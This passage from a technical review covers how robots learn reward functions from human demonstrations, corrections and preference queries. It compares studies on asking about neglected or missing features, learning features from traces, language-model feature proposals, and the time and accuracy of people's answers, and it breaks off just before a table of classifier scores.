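Merker and colleagues then had 12 participants each teach a real robot arm under three conditions by guiding it by hand. In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first carried out the movement it currently estimated to be best. In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about. In each condition, participants gave three new demonstrations on each of two tasks, one in which the distance to the person was underspecified and one in which the distance to the laptop was.

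The researchers added these demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured how much the learned reward improved. Their score is the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranks highest, divided by the range of true rewards among all test trajectories. A change of 0.02 is therefore 2% of the gap between the worst and best trajectories. The table also shows how often participants reported emphasising the underspecified feature, alone or with others; these figures come from the conference version of the paper by Merker and colleagues.

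| | Unguided | After watching the robot | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Emphasised the underspecified feature | 20 of 24 tasks | 15 of 24 tasks | 23 of 24 tasks |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| People who liked it best | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The explanation led to a significantly better reward than either alternative. Without it, the extra demonstrations made the reward slightly worse. People missed the underspecified feature in 9 of 24 tasks when they watched the robot, though those who preferred this condition liked having a concrete movement to correct. Workload did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising because everyone moved the same arm the same number of times.

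However, the main comparison used the separate betas only in the explanation condition. Merker and colleagues argue that this is fair, because the robot can assume that people concentrated on the laptop only if it asked them to. They also analysed the demonstrations without the separate betas, and the score in the explanation condition then changed by −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When they applied the separate betas in all three conditions, the explanation condition was still slightly ahead, but the differences were no longer significant (smallest p = 0.183).

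The benefit in this study came from combining the demonstrations with knowledge of what to learn from each one. The study doesn't show that naming a feature leads people to give better demonstrations. Naming the feature provides some of that knowledge, because it gives the robot a reason to rely on the new demonstrations when learning the laptop weight. But the robot makes its diagnosis before it asks, so it could reduce the old demonstrations' influence on that weight without asking. A fairer test of the question would make that change in every condition and use the special betas for new demonstrations only in the explanation condition. With 12 people, the study could also have missed a moderate difference.

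The wording of the request may have limited the benefit. On average, people kept the mug only slightly further from the named object after an explanation, but they differed much more from one another. In the task about distance to the person, the standard deviation of this feature across participants was 0.099 with an explanation, 0.022 in the unguided condition and 0.031 after watching the robot. Some people thought the robot wanted to see a safe working distance and moved closer to the object, while others moved as far away as possible. Merker and colleagues suggest showing the intended behaviour as well as naming the feature.

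### Targeted preference queries instead of new demonstrations

Asking for more demonstrations relies on a teacher who has already struggled to show what matters. In their follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues keep the diagnosis but then use preference queries instead.

A robot would normally form its belief about the weights from demonstrations, then refine it with queries. If the teacher neglected the laptop, the robot starts out confident in the wrong weights. Merker and colleagues approximate the belief with a Gaussian (a bell curve in several dimensions) and edit it before the first query.

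| Group of features | Change to the belief about their weights |
|---|---|
| Well taught | Keep what the demonstrations taught |
| Underspecified | Flatten it, so that no weight starts out more likely than another |
| Irrelevant | Shrink it towards zero |

An informed prior pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. To decide which features are irrelevant, the robot asks GPT-5.2 about each one ten times and takes the majority answer. The pull is stronger when more of the answers agree. If seven of the ten say that the apple is irrelevant, the pull is 70% of its full strength. Full strength matches how certain the robot typically is about the well-taught features.

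Flattening the robot's belief about a neglected feature can reduce the number of answers it needs to learn the feature's weight. Suppose the true laptop weight is 0.6, but the careless demonstrations have left the robot with a belief centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The true weight is four standard deviations away, so the robot considers it about 3,000 times less likely than 0. The robot then shows two paths that differ only in their distance from the laptop. A teacher with a weight of 0 would pick each path half the time, so a single answer can favour 0.6 over 0 by no more than 2 to 1. The robot would need at least 12 consistent answers to consider the two weights equally likely, whereas a robot with a flat belief considers them equally likely from the start.

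The edited belief also leads to better questions. The robot chooses queries by information gain, and most of its remaining uncertainty is now about the underspecified features, so it tends to pick pairs of trajectories that differ in them. It can also name one of these features and ask the teacher to focus on it when comparing the trajectories.

The simulations covered the mug task and a task in which the arm carries a pointed utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. In each task, the simulated teacher neglected one or two of the four relevant features, giving 20 combinations across both tasks. Averaged over these, the informed prior achieved a reward 13.0% higher than the standard method did after 5 queries and 11.3% higher after 10. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after 4 queries in the stove task, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the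 utensil pointed at them.

Tests of other versions help explain the gain. Shrinking the irrelevant weights without flattening the underspecified ones helped, but less than doing both. The informed prior also beat a version that chose queries about the underspecified features but kept the original belief. The robot therefore benefits from both discarding misleading evidence and asking more relevant questions. The Gaussian approximation alone made the standard method worse, so it can't explain the improvement.

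Merker and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a stand-in for a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to the cat, the arm still carried the knife much closer to it after 10 queries with the standard method than with the informed prior.

If the robot wrongly diagnoses a well-taught feature as underspecified, it throws away what it has learned about that feature. In the simulations, a robot that made this mistake started with a worse reward than one with the correct diagnosis, and it needed several answers to replace the lost information.

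### Why focusing on one feature for too long hurts

When the simulated teacher had neglected one feature and the robot kept asking it to focus on that feature, the learned reward improved quickly and then got worse. The robot learned from the answers that the feature mattered, but not how much relative to the others.

The robot keeps the sum of the squared weights at or below 1. Suppose the mug task's four features are equally important, with true weights of 0.5 each when every feature is defined so that more is better. A teacher who looks only at the laptop will keep choosing the path further from it. Each answer fits a large laptop weight better than a small one, so that weight may grow to 0.9. The limit then leaves at most about 0.25 for each of the other three. The robot now treats the laptop as more than three times as important as keeping the mug upright, and may tip the coffee to get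 further from the laptop.

This decline didn't occur when the teacher had neglected two features. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the teacher's focus as the robot becomes more certain about the named feature, but they haven't tested how to do this. The robot could ask a few questions about the laptop alone and then show paths that trade distance from it against uprightness.

### Twelve people answering targeted queries

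The user study for *Asking Smarter Questions* also had 12 participants, who compared pairs of simulated mug movements. Each person answered 10 queries in each of two tasks under four conditions, with or without the informed prior and with or without an explanation naming the underspecified feature.

The informed prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. The prior alone and the explanation alone did not differ significantly. With an explanation, participants also found the queries easier to answer and understood their purpose better. Average workload fell from about 25 to about 17 out of 100. However, participants' rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly, and some people disliked having to concentrate on one feature. One participant wasn't sure how much to favour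 that feature over the others.

The explanation helped human teachers, but in the simulations the standard method eventually did worse with explanations than without them. A likely reason is that the simulated teacher weighed all the features correctly even without guidance, while people watching two moving arms may miss a difference in distance unless told to look for it. People may also keep the other features in mind after an explanation, whereas the simulated teacher ignored them completely.

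A simulated teacher produced the careless demonstrations in this study. The participants gave none of their own, and they all started from the same set for each task. This made the conditions easier to compare, but the significance tests show only that the result is likely to hold for other people, not that it would hold for other sets of demonstrations.

Merker and colleagues compared the workload in the explanation conditions with that of the earlier study's participants, who had given demonstrations after an explanation.

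| Average rating (0 to 100) | Preference queries | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Only the difference in physical demand is significant. Clicking on a preferred video is much less tiring than moving a robot arm, but there is no clear evidence that it takes less mental effort. The comparison is between separate groups of people who did different amounts of work (10 queries per task or three demonstrations), and it does not show which method teaches the robot more for the same effort.

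### Working out what matters without asking

Some methods are designed to get the same information without asking a question. Masked IRL, by Hwang and colleagues, penalises a learned reward for depending on irrelevant parts of the scene, and is also designed to complete vague instructions. If a person says only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between its start and end points. If the demonstration bends away from the laptop, the model can infer that the person meant "Stay away from the laptop".

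In tests with instructions that left out either the object or what to do about it, the model's suggestions included the correct meaning 76.4% of the time. Hwang and colleagues then measured how well the model identified the relevant parts of the scene, using an F1 score, which combines the share of its selections that are relevant with the share of the relevant parts it finds. Completing the vague instructions raised the score from 0.67 to 0.78, about half of the way to the 0.88 it reached with instructions that were clear from the start.

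On a real robot arm, the gap between the system's chosen trajectories and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller than for an earlier method that also learns from language. With a perfect list of relevant parts, the gap was 59.4% smaller, so better information about what matters would still have helped. Hwang and colleagues mention human feedback as one way to get it, along with estimates of the system's uncertainty. The system would need those estimates to know when to ask.

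In MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*, Hwang describes the system as useful for people who don't want to spell out every detail of a task. It suits a teacher who showed the right behaviour but described it vaguely. It helps less when the teacher neglected a feature. If the teacher paid no attention to the laptop, the demonstration may not bend away from it, and comparing the demonstration with the shortest path would then reveal nothing about the laptop.

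*QuickLAP* (2025) uses what a person says while physically correcting a robot. When someone pushes the robot's arm away from an obstacle, the movement changes several features at once. A language model uses the person's words to identify which of these changes the robot should learn from. The words give the robot information similar to an answer to a feature query, but only about things the person thought to mention.

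Another approach is to model inattention directly. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated 100 drives by a driver with limited attention on a road with ice patches and cones, then fitted an ordinary reward to the drives as if the driver had noticed everything. The behaviour produced by this reward was noisier than the original driver's and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also largely avoided one of the two ice patches between the cones, although the original driver had crossed both about equally often.

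In Merker and colleagues' model, by contrast, a teacher who neglects a feature behaves exactly like one who is indifferent to it. Whether a learner can detect inattention from behaviour alone therefore depends on how inattention affects behaviour. A driver who plans a route without noticing the ice may show signs of inattention that are absent when a teacher merely lets a distance vary. A robot that could recognise such signs would have less need to ask.

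### Showing what would have worked and asking what is irrelevant

In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) ask whether a feature matters, but only after the robot has failed. In their example, a robot that has practised with ceramic and metal mugs crashes when told to fetch a glass one. The user may not realise that the mug's material caused the crash and could blame the coffee table instead.

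The system asks the user for one demonstration of the correct behaviour, then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act as demonstrated. If the robot would have succeeded with a ceramic mug, the system shows the user this imagined success next to the real failure and asks whether the material should matter. If the user says no, the system trains the robot on copies of the demonstration with mugs of other materials. If the user says yes, for instance because they don't count a glass as a mug, the system doesn't make these copies.

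Peng and colleagues tested the questions with 20 people, who each judged 12 failures in simulated navigation and object-moving tasks. Participants answered first after seeing only the failure, then again after seeing the imagined success. They identified the cause significantly more often the second time, though having a second attempt may explain some of the gain. The improvement was largest in the task with the most possible causes, which had 29 shapes and 81 colours.

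The study also measured how well people answer a question about relevance, which is rarely done. When the changed feature mattered to the task, as colour does in "go to the blue object", participants said so 79% of the time. Their answers were significantly different when the same kind of feature was irrelevant, so they weren't giving the same answer regardless of the task.

A reliability of 79% is lower than the 90% assumed in the earlier laptop calculations. With the same error rate for irrelevant features, it would reduce the value of the answer to "Does the distance to the laptop matter?" from 1.02 to 0.60 when there is a 30% chance that the distance matters. The error is also the more harmful kind, because after a wrong "no" the system trains the robot to ignore something important.

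In a pilot study, Peng and colleagues asked five people to pick all the relevant features without this help, and none did better than chance. Two included extra features because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three left out features because they didn't imagine that the scene could change. They mentioned the colour but not the shape when told to put an object on a blue pan, since the target was already a pan. An open question such as "Which features matter?" can provide a lot of information in theory, but these people needed to see an alternative before they could answer it.

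The method needs a list of possible features and software that can edit each one in an image. It can also only be used after a failure, when harm such as spilled coffee may already have happened. Merker and colleagues' approach can raise the issue before a failure, but it doesn't show people what the feature changes.

### Indifference and false alarms

Neither of Merker and colleagues' user studies tested a teacher who may or may not care about the feature, which is the case that makes the question necessary. In both studies, the researchers told participants to keep the mug upright, low, and away from the laptop and people, so everyone had a reason to care about every feature, and the true reward was known. The researchers also gave the robot the correct diagnosis, so it never asked about a feature that the initial demonstrations had covered well.

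The initial demonstrations in both studies were fixed in advance, so they also don't show whether variance reveals what real teachers neglect. A person may pay attention to the laptop for half a movement and then forget it, but the method assumes attention stays the same throughout.

Researchers tell participants what to want so that they have a true reward to compare the learned one against. *CRED* (2026), which designs environments and comparisons for preference queries, told participants in its user study to avoid moving over electronics in one task and crossing asphalt roads in another. Other ways of testing a learner don't require assigned preferences. Basu and colleagues let people judge the driving that resulted from their own answers, and Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether the learner could predict people's later choices. Either approach would work with participants who really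 are indifferent to the laptop.

Such participants could show whether the question creates a preference. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop may infer from "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop" that they should keep away from it. Suppose the robot shows them two paths whose distances from the laptop differ by 60 centimetres at one point, and the hint leads them to pick the more distant path 75% of the time instead of 50%. With a beta of 1, the robot would infer a laptop weight of about 1.8, when the true weight is 0. New demonstrations carry a similar risk, because the robot gives them a high beta for the feature it has just mentioned.

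Merker and colleagues rely on the language model's filter to prevent most questions about features the teacher doesn't care about. They leave a different version for later work, in which the robot first names the uncertain features and asks whether they matter, then collects demonstrations only for those that do. Answering "no" would spare a teacher who doesn't care about a feature the extra demonstrations, but a mistaken "no" would still leave the robot without demonstrations for a feature that matters.

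## Experiments on features missing from the learner's list

In the earlier example, the robot has no feature for the distance to a page of handwritten notes. Even if the teacher correctly answers its questions about uprightness, height, the laptop and the person, the robot can still carry a dripping mug over the notes. If it asks which of its features explains a detour around the notes, the teacher has to name a wrong one or decline to answer. Declining is ambiguous, because people also decline when several listed features matter about equally.

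### When no weights explain the teacher

The robot can sometimes notice the gap, because the teacher's behaviour then looks like a poor choice under every set of weights. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a test on this idea. Their robot doesn't fix beta, the rationality parameter, in advance but learns it together with the weights w:

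new belief in (w, beta) ∝ old belief in (w, beta) × P(what the teacher did | w, beta)

To fix the scale, the robot considers only sets of weights whose squares add up to 1. If the most likely beta is below a chosen threshold for every set of weights, the robot concludes that its features don't explain the teacher's behaviour.

Suppose the robot knows only two features, distance to the laptop and height, and the teacher can choose among five paths. One is far from the laptop, one is close to it, one is high and one is low. The fifth is average on both features and bends around the notes. Each feature is scaled from −1 to 1. A teacher who cares only about keeping away from the laptop would choose as follows.

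| Beta | Chance of the path far from the laptop | Chance of the detour around the notes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 45% | 16% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.7% |

If the three values of beta start out equally likely, a demonstration of the path far from the laptop raises the probability that beta is 5 from 33% to 60%. A demonstration of the detour lowers it to 2%. Whatever the weights, the detour's reward is the average of the other four rewards, so the detour's probability never exceeds 20%, and it reaches 20% only when beta is 0.

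Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When the researchers told participants to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high beta and the right weights. When they told participants to keep the arm away from their bodies, for which the robot had no feature, beta was low for all weights.

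The test can fail to detect a missing feature if a listed feature changes along with it. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the laptop mattered. The test can also raise a false alarm. When participants had to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, while the best path under the robot's feature drops to the table at once. A single demonstration therefore looked careless, although the robot learned the right weights from all 12 together.

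For a physical correction, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving, the robot needs a faster estimate. It compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

beta ≈ k / (2λ·(size of the push² − size of the smallest push²))

k is the number of dimensions of the push (seven for an arm with seven joints), and λ measures how much people mind the effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes efficiently, straight down. Someone who twists the wrist to level the cup may also lower it as a side effect, but with much more effort than a straight push would take. With λ = 1 and a push whose squared size is 5, beta is 3.5 if the smallest squared size is 4, and 0.8 if it is 0.5. In data from 12 more people, the estimate of beta was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting.

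A robot that assumes a fixed beta learns something false from every push it can't explain. In one of the paper's examples, a person tries to turn the cup upright, and the robot changes its weight on distance to the table and begins to oscillate. With an estimated beta, it leaves that weight almost unchanged, but the cup is still tilted. Bobu and colleagues suggest that in collaborative tasks the robot could stop and ask for clarification. The question would have to be broad, because a low beta doesn't identify the missing feature and can also result from careless teaching when no feature is missing.

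### Teaching a feature by moving away from it

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks the person for feature traces once its confidence is low. These are movements from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach distance to the notes, the person would hold the mug right above them and move it away until the distance felt comfortable, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights.

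A neural network learns the feature from the order of the points along each trace. Its inputs describe the scene, such as the positions of the robot's joints and of nearby objects, and its output f is the strength of the feature, from 0 to 1. For any two points on a trace, the earlier one should have the higher value:

P(earlier is higher) = exp(f(earlier)) / (exp(f(earlier)) + exp(f(later)))

Training adjusts the network to make these probabilities as high as possible. If the network assigns 0.8 to the earlier point and 0.3 to the later one, the probability is 62%, and a wider gap would raise that probability. The traces in the robot experiments had 39 points on average. A trace of that length contains 39·38/2 = 741 pairs, so ten traces provide about 7,400 comparisons without the person putting a number on any distance.

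Traces can each have the right order but cover different ranges, with one running from 0.9 to 0.6 and another from 0.4 to 0.1. The training therefore also pushes all starting points towards one value and all end points towards another. The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and uses the correction it couldn't explain to update that weight, which sets how much the feature counts.

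The main comparison was with a network that learns a reward from whole demonstrations, a form of inverse reinforcement learning. In each of three tasks, both learners had two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third, which was the distance to the laptop, the table or the person, depending on the task. An expert provided up to ten demonstrations for the network and up to ten traces for the other method. The demonstrations were longer, averaging 61 points, so the network had more data.

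The rewards learned with traces were closer to the true reward than those learned from demonstrations at every amount of data (p < 0.0001), and they improved steadily as the number of traces grew. The rewards learned from demonstrations showed no such trend and depended heavily on which demonstrations the network received. The robot's movements between 100 random pairs of start and end points were also better with traces (p = 0.0001). Bobu and colleagues' explanation is that a demonstration has to convey both what the features are and how to trade them off, and that it rarely visits bad states, such as the space right above the laptop, where a trace starts.

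Twelve people then taught the same three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor, because the pandemic prevented a study with the real robot. Each gave ten traces per feature after a practice round. The errors in their features were much closer to an expert's than to an untrained network's, and did not differ significantly from the expert's (p = 0.096). Rewards built on these features still beat the rival method, even though that method had an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. But the researchers used an expert's corrections to set the weights, so the participants taught only the features.

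All 12 participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues argue that a person who has just corrected a robot will know what they were trying to correct. This is plausible when the robot is holding a cup over a laptop, but less so for something like comfort, which the paper mentions as a feature people may not know how to demonstrate.

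Teaching every feature this way is harder. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to a robot that starts with an empty feature list. The person teaches the features one at a time, then gives demonstrations that show how to combine them. This approach beat learning from demonstrations alone most of the time, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

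The choice of inputs also matters, because a network that received both positions and orientations often picked up accidental patterns in the traces. The 2021 experiments therefore used only one kind of input for each feature. An automatic rule chose the right kind about 85% of the time. The robot could also ask the person, who would only have to say whether the new feature is about where the mug is or how it is tilted.

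### Learning a reward without explicit features

A robot could avoid missing features by not using a list of them. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train a network that takes the state of the robot and its surroundings and outputs a reward directly. The robot makes slightly altered copies of each demonstration, and the network learns to score the original above the copies. It learns from corrections in a similar way, and from preference queries by scoring the preferred movement higher.

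With six inputs from each of 15 people (two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences), the method learned to carry a cup low over a table, keep away from the person, or scoop and pour. It did better than two rival methods on all three tasks and better than a third method on one. None of the methods used features, so this study doesn't show whether features would have helped.

Simulations addressed that question by comparing the method with Feature Expansive Reward Learning. Ten simulated teachers gave one demonstration and 19 corrections for each of three tasks, and each task had two relevant features. When the robot knew both features, Feature Expansive Reward Learning did better on two tasks and about equally well on the third. When one or both were missing, Mehta and Losey's method did better on all three. It did so with less data, since the simulated teachers also gave the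 other method ten traces per missing feature, which the paper doesn't count among the 20 inputs. (Another passage describes that method as learning the feature from the first four interactions, so the exact difference in data is unclear.)

This seems to contradict the 2021 result, in which a learner with traces beat one that had to work out the missing feature, but the two studies used different kinds of input. The losing network in the 2021 study learned only from whole demonstrations, while Mehta and Losey's robot received corrections one at a time and could respond to each. In both cases, the winning method's developers ran the comparison. Together, the two papers support the view that a complete list of good features reduces the data a learner needs, and that a learner without one needs input aimed at its current mistakes.

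An incomplete list of features can be worse than no list. In another simulation, each of 500 simulated teachers, with random weights on three features, gave a demonstration and answered ten preference queries. With all three features, the Bayesian method from Bıyık, Losey and colleagues' 2021 article did better than the network. With one feature missing, the Bayesian method got worse as it received more answers, because it attributed every choice to the two features it had.

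Learning without features can also go wrong when the teacher neglects something. The method assumes that the altered copies are worse than the original demonstration. If a distracted teacher moves the mug close to the laptop, some of the copies will pass further away, and the network will learn to score them lower. Mehta and Losey acknowledge that a persistent bias in a person's input would make their method learn incorrectly, and suggest finding out which types of feedback are biased and which are reliable.

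The robot also loses the ability to ask feature queries. It can't ask whether the distance to the notes matters, because no part of its network represents that distance alone. It also can't tell people what to look for when they compare two movements, and such guidance improved the learned rewards in Merker and colleagues' second user study. The robot can still ask good preference queries. Mehta and Losey train three networks on the same data and show people pairs of movements that the networks rank differently, which worked better in simulation than choosing pairs at random.

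Katz, Maleki and colleagues, in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, keep four hand-written driving features (staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions) and train a network to learn a fifth from people's choices. Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of simulated trajectories. The researchers used 70 of each driver's answers to train the network and 30 to select the best versions, then tested the result on 75 new pairs. The extra feature improved prediction accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose choices the four original features already predicted best.

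This method asks people only for choices, so they don't have to know which features are missing. But it needs many choices, and the system picked its questions using the four original features, so the questions weren't chosen to reveal missing ones. The learned feature is also a mixture, which for one driver combined heading, collision avoidance and a liking for the space to the left of the other car. The driver would not understand a question about whether that feature matters. A feature learned from traces is easier to ask about, because the person who taught it knows what it is.

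None of these networks can learn a feature that its inputs don't determine. Katz and colleagues gave their network the distance to the other car but not its direction, so it couldn't tell being in front from being behind. After they added an input about whether the cars were moving apart, the network showed that the same driver preferred to be in front. Similarly, if a robot's cameras or software don't register the notes on the table, neither traces nor comparisons will teach it to avoid them.

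### Language models as proposers of features

A language model can suggest features that might be missing from the learner's list. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) starts from pairs of demonstrations that seem like they should be the same but aren't. For example, a person guiding a robot to throw away a can steers it straight across a shirt on the floor but around a drill. The instruction is the same both times, so it doesn't explain the difference.

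The method then takes these steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a list of what the two scenes have in common and how they differ. It proposes preferences that could explain the change, such as avoiding electronics, and gives each a probability.
2. If one explanation stands out, the robot adopts it. If the probabilities are too spread out, it asks the person to state the preference in words. The measure of spread is entropy, with a threshold of 1. A split of 80%, 10% and 10% falls below the threshold, while an even split among three explanations is above it.
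3. GPT-4 uses the preference to decide which objects in a scene are relevant, and the robot learns from demonstrations with everything else masked out.

After seeing a person avoid a drill, a real four-legged robot also avoided a laptop. A learner with a feature only for distance to the drill would have had no reason to avoid the laptop. In simulations of nine common preferences, such as avoiding hot objects, the method tended to succeed more often than one that used only the instruction, but the improvement was significant for only four.

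Twelve people then took part in a study of more personal preferences, such as a favourite food, which a language model can't guess. GPT-4's probabilities were more spread out for these tasks, as they should be for the robot to know when to ask. Participants found stating a preference in a sentence much less effortful and frustrating than correcting a list of relevant features. Robots that asked also succeeded more often than robots that didn't. But the significance test compared them only with a version that ignored preferences altogether, so it doesn't establish how much asking adds to GPT-4's best guess.

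The robot learns a behaviour, not a reward function, so it finds out that electronics matter but not how much. Peng and colleagues note that their method uses the fact that behaviour changed, but not how it changed. GPT-4's proposals are also limited by its input, which is only a written description of the scene. In the simulations, that description came from a fixed vocabulary of up to 48 objects and 17 colours and textures. Most failures on the real robot occurred because the software detected an object but described it badly.

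Language models can also propose features for an explicit reward. The language model suggests a feature that could account for the demonstrations, and inverse reinforcement learning fits the weights. If the demonstrations are still unlikely under the fitted reward, the language model suggests another feature. For the mug, it might first suggest the distance to the edge of the table and then, if that doesn't explain the detours, the distance to the notes. This requires no further input from the teacher, but a feature that fits the demonstrations isn't necessarily the one the teacher had in mind.

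### How often the proposals are wrong

A list of proposed features can leave out one that matters or include one that doesn't. Most experiments measure only the final behaviour, so they can't separate these errors from others. Peng and colleagues had participants pick out the relevant features by hand and used those selections to define success in the test, but they report only how often the robot succeeded, not how far GPT-4's selections differed from people's. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' 2026 experiment, a language model wrote ten features that improved predictions, which is evidence that the list was useful but doesn't show what was missing from it.

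The closest measurements come from Hwang and colleagues' 2025 work on vague instructions. The language model's suggestions missed the intended meaning of these instructions in almost a quarter of cases. With clear instructions, its F1 score for choosing the relevant parts of the scene, which reflects both missed parts and irrelevant selections, was 0.88. But the model chose from a given description of the scene, which is easier than thinking of a feature nobody has listed.

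A longer list of proposed features is more likely to include an irrelevant one that matches the teacher's behaviour by chance. Suppose a robot has five demonstrations, some with a detour and some without, and a language model proposes 20 irrelevant yes/no features, such as whether there is a fork on the table. If each feature has an even chance of matching the teacher's behaviour in any one demonstration, it has a 1 in 32 chance of matching in all five. The chance that at least one of the 20 matches in all five is 47%. More demonstrations would reveal the coincidence, but the robot could also ask the teacher whether the feature matters.

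A relevant feature that the language model fails to propose is harder to catch, because the robot has nothing specific to ask about. Researchers could measure how often this happens by removing a feature known to matter from a robot's list and counting how often the language model fails to restore it. In the same experiment, they could record how often the robot's confidence drops without the feature, since that drop would prompt it to ask the teacher an open question.

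## Studies of the people who answer: time, effort and accuracy

To answer any question from a robot, a person has to stop, listen, work out what the question means and reply. The decision rules described earlier represent all of this as a single penalty per question, and their designers mostly assume its value. Experiments with people have measured several parts of this burden, though often for questions other than feature queries.

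### The questions people ask when they are learning

Cakmak and Thomaz expected people to find it easy to answer the kinds of question that people tend to ask. To identify these, they put 12 people in the robot's position. Each participant watched videos of a task with coloured blocks, circles and bins, asked the experimenter at least three questions about it, and then performed it from a new starting arrangement. The four tasks were abstract versions of everyday ones, such as making a sandwich or adding salt, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

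Each person asked an average of about 41 questions, of which 82% were feature queries, 14% label queries and 4% demonstration queries. Feature queries included any question about an aspect of the task in general terms. Of these, 35% took the form "Must f equal this?", 28% "Does f matter?", 27% "May f equal this?" and 10% "What may f be?" Questions about whether a feature matters were therefore about 23% of the total.

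Of the questions people asked, 81% were yes/no, although an open question can provide more information per answer. People used an action or gesture with 59% of their feature queries. For example, one participant tried out several grips while asking whether it mattered how a block was held.

The experimenter told participants not to ask what the tasks were for, saying that nobody could explain this to a robot. Someone learning a real job might well ask about its purpose, and the answer would help a learner trying to infer a reward. The 82% is therefore a share of only the questions the study allowed. It does fit the hypothesis in *Asking useful questions* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2015) that people would often rather ask questions such as whether a feature is relevant than ask for an item's label.

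### Answering a robot's questions

In a second experiment, 18 people taught three skills to Simon, a humanoid robot, by moving its arm. They demonstrated each skill twice, and Simon then asked two questions about it. It asked label queries about pouring cereal, demonstration queries about adding salt and feature queries about pouring a soft drink. The table shows the average times and how many participants ranked each type of question first.

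| | Feature query | Label query | Demonstration query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds for the robot to ask | 9.6 | 14.1 | 7.4 |
| Seconds for the person to answer | 7.2 | 3.3 | 24.1 |
| **Total seconds** | **16.7** | **17.4** | **31.4** |
| Ranked smartest | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked most informative | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Ranked easiest to answer | 5 | 10 | 3 |

A feature query took about half as long as a demonstration query, but only slightly less time than a label query. The robot spent most of each label query carrying out the whole movement, so with a faster robot, label queries would be quicker than feature queries. Only the smartness ranking showed a statistically significant difference. One participant said the feature question "actually made me think", which may be why some people found it both smarter and harder.

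The average answering time for feature queries includes a few cases in which non-native English speakers didn't understand the question and the experimenter had to repeat it. Without these cases, the average answer took 4.1 seconds, and the total falls to 13.6 seconds. A designer should probably plan with the higher figure, because misunderstandings will also happen in people's homes, where there is no experimenter to explain.

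The study's design limits what these numbers show about feature queries in general. Each type of question was paired with only one skill. The feature queries went with pouring a soft drink, so a preference for them could partly reflect how people felt about that task. The experimenters also scripted the questions, and Simon asked everyone the same ones whatever they had demonstrated. The two feature queries were about whether to keep a certain orientation at the start and whether pouring from different heights was allowed. Neither was about whether a feature matters, so the study provides no timing for that question. Simon also didn't learn from the answers, so we can't calculate how much it would have gained per second.

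Fifteen of the 18 participants answered the feature queries with a plain yes or no. One of the others explained that the question about pouring height had no yes/no answer because "it depended". In the cereal task, a participant said yes to the robot but later wrote on the questionnaire that the movement would work only with a full box. Some people kept their answers short because they doubted the robot would understand anything longer.

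A learner that records such an answer as an unconditional yes will make mistakes when the box is half empty. "It depends" would be much more useful, because it can show that the robot's list is missing a feature, here how full the box is. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend building robots that can interpret answers like "sometimes".

### Judging words instead of documents

Research on text classification, where the idea of feature queries came from, has better data on accuracy. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006), eight people judged single words and short phrases for five classification problems, such as telling baseball posts from hockey posts. For each problem, the researchers took the 20 terms that best separated the categories in the full set of labelled documents and mixed them with much less useful ones. Participants saw one term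 at a time and marked it "relevant" or "not relevant/don't know".

Participants took 2.8 seconds on average to judge a term and 14.3 seconds to assign a whole document to a category. They marked 65% of the top 20 terms as relevant, and 58% of the terms they marked were in the top 20. For a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents, the corresponding figures were only 38% and 35%. Reading and labelling those 50 documents would take a person about 12 minutes. People judging the same terms agreed substantially with one another.

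Judging a term took a fifth as long as judging a document, but participants found it slightly harder. They rated terms 3.8 and documents 4.2 on a scale where 5 is very easy. Those who knew little about a topic found the terms especially difficult, and one person didn't realise that "ct" stood for cents until they read the documents. But another participant, who had no background in finance and often confused reports of earnings with reports of acquisitions, recognised 14 of the 20 useful terms for earnings and wrongly marked five others as useful.

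Raghavan and colleagues multiplied the values of the marked words by 10 and left the other words unchanged, so the classifier could still learn from useful words that people had missed. They then ran simulations with people's recorded judgments, in which the program asked about one document and up to ten words per round. The table shows the classifier's F1 scores, on which 1 is perfect.

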